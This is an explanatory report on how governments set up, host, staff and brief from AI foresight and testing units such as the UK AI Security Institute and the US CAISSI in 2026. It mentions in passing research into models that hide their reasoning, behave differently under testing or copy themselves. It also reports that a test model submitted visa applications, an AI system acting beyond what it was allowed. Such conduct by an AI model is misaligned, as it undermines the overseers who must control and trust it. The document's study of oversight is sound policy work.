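# Government foresight units for AI: how they are set up, staffed, briefed from and kept up to date

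## What a government AI foresight unit does

A government AI foresight unit is a team of technical and policy specialists inside government. It assesses what the most advanced AI systems can do and what may come next, and tells political leaders early enough for them to act. The best-known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023. The United States has a testing centre in its Department of Commerce, the European Union has an AI Office with a scientific advisory panel, and Australia, Canada and Japan have their own institutes. None of these bodies existed before 2023, and several changed their name or parent department in 2026.

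In government, foresight means organised work to anticipate developments and their consequences so that ministers can prepare decisions in advance. The practice is much older than modern AI. The US Congress, for example, had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. AI is harder for a foresight team to assess than flood risk or an ageing population because private companies hold so much of the knowledge.

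### Where the knowledge sits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A few companies build these models, and their staff see new ones before anyone else, but ministers, legislators and officials must decide how much risk the public should bear. In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers on scientific evidence, wrote in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that developers may have a fair idea of when their next models will arrive and what they will do, while anyone without access to models in development will still find them hard to monitor.

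Governments can ask AI companies about the technology's progress. Sunak did so at a Downing Street meeting in 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. AISI grew out of that conversation.

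Company testimony is an unreliable basis for public decisions. GO-Science pointed out that developers compete for investment and that a reputation for powerful models helps them attract it, so commercial incentives very probably influence both what industry figures say in public and what they tell officials in private. Companies can also hold things back. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed the report, which an opposition leader had raised with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons.

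Even if AI developers were completely candid, much would remain unknown. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", and GO-Science noted that developers cannot fully explain the inner workings of their systems or predict with certainty what comes next. A foresight unit therefore has to deal both with facts that others know but government doesn't and with questions that nobody can answer yet. The speed of government matters too. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves relative to the institutions that have to respond to it.

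Each of those difficulties calls for a different kind of work: finding out what exists, judging what may come, and informing decision-makers. AISI does some of each. The American centre mostly tests models, while GO-Science mostly judges what may come, as it has no laboratory for testing frontier models.

### Finding out what exists

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute's research questions include how far AI systems can assist a cyber attack, how well safety features prevent misuse, and how capable the systems are of doing their own AI research or copying themselves. The institute runs some of these tests with pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the developer makes it available to others.

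Other evaluations don't need the developer's permission. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses the testing centre, gives the example of an assessment of GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The government has the same access to such a model as everyone else, but it depends on the developer for access to an unreleased one.

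Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. It can pick up changes that evaluations miss because nobody has thought to test for them, but it settles fewer questions. For example, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Finding such a change requires someone to monitor incoming reports, since testing models would not reveal it. The figure alone does not show whether the models had improved, more attackers had learned to use them, or victims had become quicker to spot AI at work, but it can help a unit decide what to investigate next.

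The word "regular" in that definition matters more for AI than for most subjects. In 2023 GO-Science described AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps, as frequently getting stuck in loops. In 2026 AISI told the Prime Minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The GO-Science description was fair when it was written, but a minister still relying on it in 2026 would have been badly misinformed.

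### Judging what may come

Tests show what AI models can do now, and extending the trend in their results can predict later performance to some extent. GO-Science observed that over the previous decade larger models, trained with more computing power, had performed better on standard tests in a fairly regular way. But researchers had also reported abilities that nobody designed into a model and that appeared only above a certain size. Experts dispute how many of those cases are real. If even some are, the trend in existing abilities cannot predict the new ones, which are often what a minister has reason to worry about.

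A forecast states how probable a defined event is by a defined date. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that, before the end of 2027, an AI model will complete without help a software project that takes a skilled engineer three months. When the date comes, anyone can check whether it happened. Many well-known predictions about AI don't meet this standard. GO-Science cited surveys from 2011 to 2022 that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068. Those estimates include a probability and a date, but the event is poorly defined, since experts disagree about what a system would have to do to qualify. The experts GO-Science itself consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some answered "never". Some of that spread comes from different expectations about the future, and some presumably comes from different ideas of what human-level AI means.

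A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Officials use scenarios to test plans. GO-Science wrote five in 2023, all set in 2030. They varied in how capable AI systems had become, who owned and had access to them, how well safety measures worked, how the public felt about AI, and the state of geopolitics. GO-Science produced another five in 2026. Aldane reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that their purpose was to make policy development "more robust".

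Stress-testing a draft policy means working out what would happen to it in each future. For example, a policy that relies on a handful of companies checking who their customers are may do well if those companies keep control of the best models, but fail if open-weight models catch up. This is useful to officials even if nobody predicts which future is coming.

People often confuse scenarios with forecasts. A minister who reads five scenarios and asks which one will happen is asking for a forecast, and a unit that picks one defeats the purpose of writing five. GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", prone to overestimating or underestimating technological progress and stronger in combination with qualitative judgement. That seems right as a warning against relying on a single figure, but it is a weaker reason for leaving probabilities out. A minister deciding whether to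 spend money this year needs some sense of the odds, and without a number from the unit will tend to rely on their own unstated guess.

### Telling those who decide

Briefing means giving a finding to someone with the power to act on it, in a form that person can use and with the uncertainty left in. One way is to give a specialist ongoing direct access to the head of government. Jade Leung became AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor, while remaining at AISI, and was to report directly to Starmer and the science secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). Another way is to write to the head of government, as AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), did on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. A unit can also brief other countries' governments, and AISI counts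 informing allied governments as part of its work.

A government AI foresight unit needs to work on briefing throughout a project, not just at the end. If it tests AI systems well but briefs badly, its technical papers will be read mainly by other researchers rather than policymakers. It also needs evidence of its own, because otherwise even good briefings will mostly repeat what companies have told it.

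### Regulators, funders and adoption teams

A foresight unit can usually only gather information and advise, while a regulator makes or enforces binding rules and can order companies to act. NIST tasks CAISI with establishing voluntary agreements with developers, and the centre's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposed US laws that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also effectively make the testing centre a regulator by letting it require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

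The line between foresight and regulation is already less clear than the official descriptions suggest. Hashim and colleagues treat government approval before release as the Trump administration's current approach, which one of the bills would formalise. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, which is the kind of deadline a regulator sets.

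The European Union's AI Act of 2024 joins the two functions. It allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. A company cannot easily refuse a body that can fine it, but its engineers may well talk less freely to that body.

Research funders pay other people to do research, usually on questions the researchers choose. In *Super Intelligence*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes itself as a major federal funder of AI research. AISI also gives grants, worth more than £15 million in total, but it uses them to get answers about the risks it is already working on.

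Teams that bring AI into public services are the easiest to confuse with foresight units, because they hire similar people and often sit nearby. They work out how a hospital or a tax office could use a model well. In 2024 the UK government gathered several of these teams, including the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, into one department. The UK's new AI Taskforce does largely the same kind of work. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it is meant to direct and carry out the national AI strategy, and it leads on AI adoption across the public sector. It matters to foresight because responsibility for AISI is moving into the same office, which gives the institute a short route to the Prime Minister but also places it beside a team with strong reasons to favour AI.

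### The main bodies in December 2026

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISSI was first the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that commentators still use. Its latest name reflects an executive order telling the US executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so both terms refer to the same thing.

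President Trump announced the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Accounts of its membership differ slightly. Open Magazine lists four leaders, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton leads the force and also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

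In July 2026, the new UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had included AISI and GO-Science. Two weeks later, a parliamentary committee was still asking where the department's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). On 30 November, the footer of AISI's website still listed AISI as part of DSIT.

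| Body | Job | Host | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests frontier models, studies safeguards, informs UK and allied governments | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, under a transfer announced in July 2026; before that DSIT | Government decision of 2023; access by agreement with companies |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | Scientific advice to ministers, including AI scenarios | DSIT until the break-up of July 2026 | Advisory |
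| AI Taskforce (UK) | Directs AI strategy and public-sector adoption | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Prime ministerial decision of July 2026 |
| CAISSI (US) | Unclassified evaluations of security risks; compares US and foreign models | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinates federal AI policy and dealings with companies | Reports to the President and the White House chief of staff | Presidential announcement of October 2026 |
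| AI Office (EU) | Supervises general-purpose models and can evaluate them | European Commission | AI Act of 2024, with binding powers |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to risks | European Commission | AI Act of 2024 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Monitors and tests AI, shares findings across government | Set up in the industry department | Government decision of 2025 |
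| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Set up in the industry department | Government decision of 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods and safety guidance | Set up in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision of 2024 |

The EU bodies get their powers from legislation, whereas a prime minister or president can create, rename or move the British and American ones within weeks, and both did so in 2026. Countries without leading AI companies face a further disadvantage because they have less to offer developers in return for early access. Partnering with other countries is one way around this. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety.

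### The order of the work

A government that wants such a unit first has to decide where to put it and whom it answers to, because the host determines who reads the findings and often which pay rules apply. It then has to settle pay before hiring, because people with recent experience of building or testing frontier models can earn far more at the companies that make them. By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers.

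Where access to unreleased models is voluntary, a unit needs capable staff to get it, because a developer has little reason to open a model to people who could not test it properly. With access, the unit can start measuring, and it has to repeat the same measurements on successive models to show a trend. It uses the results to build forecasts and scenarios, so that it can brief ministers on what may come next as well as on recent test scores. The work is less orderly in practice, because ministers ask for advice before the tests exist and a developer can withdraw access from a unit that has been running for years.

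Judging whether the warnings were useful comes last, but the preparation starts much earlier. A warning about 2028 can be scored only once that year arrives, and only if the unit wrote down in 2026 what it expected, by when, and how sure it was.

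## Choosing where the unit sits and whom it answers to

Where a government puts a foresight unit affects whom its findings reach, how quickly they arrive, how long the unit lasts and how free its staff are to report something unwelcome. No location does well on all of these. Reach and independence conflict most often, because a leader's staff can most easily pressure the officials who sit closest to them. In 2026 both the UK and the US began moving their testing bodies toward the centre of government, the UK through a published decision and the US largely through informal arrangement.

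### Five possible hosts

The usual choice is a directorate inside a ministry, which is how AISI worked within DSIT from late 2023. A ministry provides a budget, lawyers, a payroll and a minister who answers to parliament for the unit's work. But the unit may struggle to reach other ministries. A warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks concerns the interior, defence and energy ministries as much as the science ministry, yet it has to pass up through one hierarchy and down through several others before the right people see it. A ministry also has other aims. DSIT wanted to attract technology companies to Britain, which gave its ministers some reason to prefer reassuring findings. Ministries can also be short-lived. Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, and Burnham's government broke it up three and a half years later.

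A unit in the leader's office gains reach and speed. Its staff can call several departments to a meeting in the prime minister's name, and a finding can get to the prime minister the same day. But the unit then depends on one person's interest in the subject, and three prime ministers held office in AISI's first three years. It also loses some independence, because staff at the centre of government look after the leader's reputation too. A test result that makes last month's announcement look rash is a problem for them, as it wouldn't be for a laboratory. They also tend to treat advice to the leader as confidential, so a finding may reach the leader but nobody else.

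A technical agency has roughly the opposite strengths. NIST has set measurement standards since 1901, and its staff have a strong reason to resist pressure to change a number because their reputations depend on accurate measurement. Such an agency outlasts governments, and companies are used to dealing with it. But a finding from CAISSI must go through two layers of management, NIST's and the Commerce Department's, before it reaches the White House. Agencies are also slow because they consult widely before making decisions. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Developers will probably release several new models before the final version appears.

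Governments can also give the lead to their intelligence services. President Trump took a step in this direction on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. Under the order, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify for the review. An intelligence agency can combine test results with what it knows about foreign programmes and hostile hackers, which a civilian laboratory can rarely do, and intelligence chiefs routinely brief the head of government. But because the tests are secret, a researcher who suspects that the NSA has drawn the line in the wrong place can't check, and a specialist without a security clearance can't help to improve them. An intelligence-led task force with a deadline can work faster,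 but it is also temporary.

The remaining option is a body that serves the legislature. The US Office of Technology Assessment answered to a board of senators and representatives with equal numbers from each party. Such an office can publish findings that embarrass the government, and it gives legislators advice independent of the ministers whose bill they are examining. However, it has no authority over the officials who would have to act, and companies have less reason to show it an unreleased model. Its studies also tend to follow the legislature's calendar, which is usually slow. A legislature can change its mind about a unit as easily as a prime minister can, and Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding.

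A government can choose a foresight unit's host and its audience separately. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence law to create a foresight committee in the Pentagon. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, the committee must meet every quarter, and its report is due in Congress by 31 January 2027. Its job includes assessing where AI is heading and, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported, whether adversaries are pursuing artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Being in the executive branch gives the committee access to secrets, and the defence secretary can't cancel its duty to report to Congress. But its members are senior officials with other jobs, and four meetings a year is not many for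 this subject.

### The British sequence, 2023 to 2026

The UK started with a taskforce close to the prime minister, turned it into part of a ministry, and in 2026 began to move it back to the centre of government. In June 2023 Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November the government turned the temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent part of the civil service. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and told the institute to concentrate on the gravest risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or free speech.

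Burnham's government announced the AI Taskforce and AISI's transfer together on 24 July 2026. The taskforce has several reporting lines. According to the UK government, it reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who leads it and attends Cabinet. Lord Vallance, its chair, reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. On 10 August, Ollie Ilott became its director general, leading it at official level, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

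Having this many senior people can help. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and knows how technical advice gets to a prime minister. Narayan can argue the case in Cabinet, and Romeo can press reluctant departments to cooperate. But disagreements between them could cause trouble. Suppose Narayan wanted to launch an AI system in hospitals in the spring and Vallance thought it needed six more months of testing. Both have influence, Narayan in Cabinet and Vallance with the prime minister, and the July announcement doesn't settle whose view would prevail.

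AISI moves into the same office as the taskforce, but the announcement does not put it under the taskforce's command. People who have worked in both provide much of the connection between them. Ilott was one of AISI's founding directors. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

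The government promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Leung had held that post alongside her job at AISI, so she could take the institute's findings straight to the prime minister, with nobody in between to soften them. Her new title attaches her to the taskforce. Unless the next adviser also comes from AISI, the institute will have lost its most direct route to Burnham, even though it will be nearer to him on the organisation chart.

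### How far the vaccine comparison holds

The government named the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as a model for the AI Taskforce, calling it "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The vaccine unit, chaired by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, give three main reasons for its success. Its aims could be counted in vaccines bought and doses delivered by a set date. It could act across several departments, with a ring-fenced budget and quick ministerial approval. It could also take risks, spending money while the outcome was uncertain. The article is an opinion piece by a university public affairs manager and a former Treasury adviser, who don't try to measure how much each condition contributed, but the conditions are specific enough to test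 against AI.

The countable aim is the hardest to transfer. A government can order vaccines and give them to patients, as Britain was doing by December 2020, but no purchase would protect a country from AI's risks in that way. Ministers can count some results of the adoption work, such as how many hospitals use a tool and how many hours it saves, but they can't count the results of warnings. If AISI warns that a model could help someone attack the power grid, ministers act, and no attack follows, it is very hard to tell whether the warning prevented an attack or was mistaken.

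Coleman and Lawrence propose a narrower mission for the taskforce. They want it to secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI for Britain by the end of this parliament, and to publish a target for computing capacity and electrical power within its first six months. Officials could check progress on both. But these are aims for an industrial strategy, and a government could meet them and still be surprised by what the models can do.

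The taskforce has some of the vaccine unit's authority, with a minister in Cabinet and a chair who has a line to the prime minister, but the July announcement mentions neither a ring-fenced budget nor power over other departments. Coleman and Lawrence ask for both, including the power to direct departments that hold up British AI projects. Such authority matters less for foresight than for buying or building things. A foresight unit rarely needs to overrule the energy ministry, though it does need information from it. A protected budget would be useful mainly because an annoyed minister couldn't cut it.

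Governments can copy only part of this risk-taking in their work on AI. Buying vaccines early had a limited downside, since a failed candidate cost roughly its price and a successful one was worth far more than all the orders together. A tax office that rebuilds its work around a faulty AI model would find it harder to accept the loss and move on. A foresight unit takes a risk comparable to buying vaccines early when it warns ministers before the evidence is complete. That habit seems worth copying, but it depends on leaders who don't punish the occasional false alarm.

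The comparison also leaves out differences between the sellers. Drug companies wanted the British government as a customer and had to satisfy a regulator that their vaccines worked. AI companies often gain little when a government finds a fault in an unreleased model, and their own government can also intervene. Coleman and Lawrence write that US export controls cut AISI off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

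The vaccine model does offer a way to start. Coleman and Lawrence point out that the UK had already used it for AI, with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. That taskforce lasted about five months under Hogarth before the government made it a standing institute. I think this shows the model's limits more than it counts against the model. It suits a job that has to begin quickly and will eventually be finished, but watching AI has no obvious end.

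### Growth and risk in the same office

The AI Taskforce's remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country". The July announcement covers risk mostly through AISI's transfer and a line from Narayan about using AI to "secure our country".

One argument for housing the taskforce and AISI together is that somebody has to weigh growth against risk, and a prime minister is the right person to do it. Departments that buy AI systems would also benefit from having the government's best testers nearby. Coleman and Lawrence go further and call safety capability Britain's "main strategic leverage", which would mean that work on risk also helps growth. They say AISI was one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos model before release because of its technical skill. They also suggest that AISI could lead work on technology to check whether countries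 are keeping to an agreement to slow AI development, and that British companies might then sell it.

That may be true of the work in general, but a particular finding could still be held up. Suppose AISI discovers a serious flaw in a model three weeks before the taskforce is due to launch it in job centres. Postponing the launch would cause visible problems for identifiable officials, while nobody would get credit for preventing the failure. Under that pressure, even honest officials might ask for one more round of tests before anyone tells the minister.

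The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs after long criticism that the commission favoured promotion over safety. A foresight unit doesn't grant licences, so the conflict is milder, but the remedy is similar. The prime minister can hear from both sides, as long as the people who judge the danger don't have to clear their findings with the people responsible for growth. Moving AISI into the same office without putting it under the taskforce is consistent with this separation. Putting the separation in writing would help.

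### The American centre and its three names

The US centre began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre stayed inside NIST, and a NIST presentation that month (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

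Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, argued that the change of name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. A name is weak evidence of what staff do, and the centre continued to test models. Its role as the industry's main contact in government is better evidence for Carvao's reading, because an office in that role has to keep the industry's goodwill, and unwelcome findings put some of that goodwill at risk.

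The third name, CAISSI, came after Trump's "super intelligence" executive order of 29 September 2026. The White House presented the order together with a voluntary accord with AI companies. At the presentation, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

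The changes of leadership probably did more damage than the changes of name. In April 2026 a new director left within days of starting. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. Even if Fall's short stay was planned, it left a gap at a bad time. Companies share models with the centre voluntarily, and an acting head who also runs NIST can't easily promise them how the centre will treat their secrets next year.

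### Moving toward the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, the three unnamed officials were to answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. White House involvement would therefore have begun around April, the month in which one director of the centre left and another started.

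A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership had to move closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The argument has some force, because Trump's June order asks companies for access only up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. In that time the centre would have to run its tests, write up the results and get them past NIST and the Commerce Department to someone who could call the company. A week's delay between offices would use up about a quarter of that time.

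Four weeks later, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worried that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being nearer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to its new task force.

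Both accounts of the move rely on anonymous officials, and the critics warned of a risk without claiming that anyone had changed a finding. But the word "informally" is troubling, because a formal transfer would let everyone see who supervises the staff and let Congress know whom to question. Under an informal transfer, a researcher officially reports to the acting director at NIST but gets requests from the White House. If a conclusion is softened between the draft and the final version, each side can plausibly say the other asked for the change.

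The cause of the halt in publication is less clear. The October plan can't have caused it, because members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been co-managing the centre by then, but Fall's departure and a shortage of staff would explain the gap just as well. The halt also seems to have been partial or temporary. NIST's website has the draft guide on uplift and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, both with the "super intelligence" wording that came in after September. It also has a notice about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

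Guidance on how to test helps other testers, but a member of Congress can't use it to find out whether a particular American model is dangerous. A company or a White House would have most reason to withhold the test results that would show this. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public. A carmaker can lobby that agency, but it can't easily suppress results that are already public.

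### The 120-day task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group aims to assess both while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). Trump's announcement put American leadership first and promised that the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

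The other officials Trump named to run the task force with Clayton are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. Carter also lists Vance and Bessent as members. None of these five comes from the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent. Cairncross, one of the two White House officials involved in CAISSI, has a role in the task force's work, and the centre's results may be meant to reach the task force through him.

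The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The deadline is counted from that date, so it falls on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", which presumably means keeping AI systems under their makers' control and deciding who is responsible when that control fails.

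*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described how the members divided the rest of the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the September accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

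Few arrangements would match this one for reach and speed. The chair runs the intelligence community, the group reports to the president, and the deadline is short enough to keep people's attention. Michael's reporting system could be the most useful result, because it would bring in information continuously, while a report covers only one point in time.

The mandate is weaker on independence. Whether the dangers call for binding rules is one of the main questions a risk assessment should leave open, and a group that starts with the aim of preventing overregulation has already partly answered it. An elected president is entitled to prefer light regulation, but it would be better for one group to assess the risks before different people write the policy.

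Somebody will also have to take over after the task force's deadline. Some of its February 2027 conclusions will concern 2028 and later, and its successor will need to check those judgements against events, update them and keep collecting the companies' incident reports. CAISSI would be the obvious choice, but with $10 million a year and no permanent director, it is poorly placed to take on much of this work. The Pentagon's steering committee must send Congress its own report twelve days before the task force's is due, so the government could soon have two official accounts of where AI is going and no well-funded civilian office to reconcile them.

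### What to write down at the start

A founder can settle many of these problems in a few pages before the unit hires anyone. This is easier to do early, because nobody yet knows which findings will be awkward.

The remit should list the questions the unit must answer and assign AI adoption and growth to someone else. "Advise on AI" is too broad, since a busy minister will fill the unit's time with requests about chatbots for public services. Under a better remit, the unit would assess what the most capable models can do that could cause serious harm and how that is likely to change over the next two years, and state how confident it is in its answer. The remit should also leave the policy response open.

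The unit should report to one named post, with a rule for what happens when the holder is absent or leaves. The UK's arrangement for the AI Taskforce names several people without ranking them, and the American one for CAISSI is only partly written down. The document should also list who may comment on a draft finding and, separately, who may change it. Who can dismiss the head, and on what grounds, matters at least as much. A director whom a minister can remove at short notice will think about that when writing, however good the rest of the document is. A second recipient, such as a parliamentary committee that gets the same findings in confidence, makes it harder for the first to ignore them.

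A unit created by law takes longer to set up than one created by ministerial decision, but it also takes longer to abolish. A temporary body is reasonable if the government needs an answer within months, as long as its charter names the office that will inherit its data, forecasts and company contacts. For a permanent unit, funding is a better test of the government's commitment than legal status. Congress established the Office of Technology Assessment by statute, but it still closed. A budget fixed for several years would protect a unit from a brief dispute with its minister, though not from a government determined to close it.

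The right to publish needs the most careful drafting, because security and company secrets can be either real reasons to withhold results or excuses for doing so. Under one workable rule, the unit would publish its test results by default within a fixed number of days, withholding only details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret. A minister who wanted to block more would have to do so in writing, and the unit would publish the number of such blocks each year. This protection is modest, and a determined government could get round it by not commissioning the test. But with such a rule in place, Congress would not have had to ask in August 2026 why the American centre's reports had stopped.

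## The pay gap between government and AI companies

The hardest people for a foresight unit to attract are frontier specialists, meaning researchers and engineers with recent experience of building or testing the most capable models. On its standard scale, AISI pays them at most £145,000 a year, about two-thirds of a typical research scientist's salary at OpenAI. The gap is several times larger when shares are included. AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff.

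### What governments pay

Most technical offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September 2026 job listing, *Misuse Red Team*. Each offer combines a civil service base salary with a technical allowance, an extra payment for scarce technical skill. AISI explains on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that the allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into the employee's pension. The last column below applies that rate to each base salary.

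| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

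Many recruits will get much less than the top figure. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. The listing gave Level 4 as the expected grade, with Level 5 possible for exceptional candidates.

The totals have also stayed the same. In a 2024 advert, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered £85,000 to £135,000 for Levels 4 to 6, the same range as in 2026. Between May and September 2026, it raised the Level 7 base salary from £71,525 to £74,605 but cut the allowance by the same £3,080. A new Level 7 recruit in September therefore got the same total pay as one in May, plus about £890 a year more in pension contributions.

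These salaries are still high by civil service standards. In *Lead Data Engineer* (2026), the Government Digital Service advertised £76,515 to £86,262 for a senior technical post in London. The Ministry of Justice has offered a lead data scientist up to £70,725 plus a skills allowance of up to £15,970. HM Treasury offered up to £67,500 plus an allowance of up to £10,000 for its *Lead Data Engineer* post.

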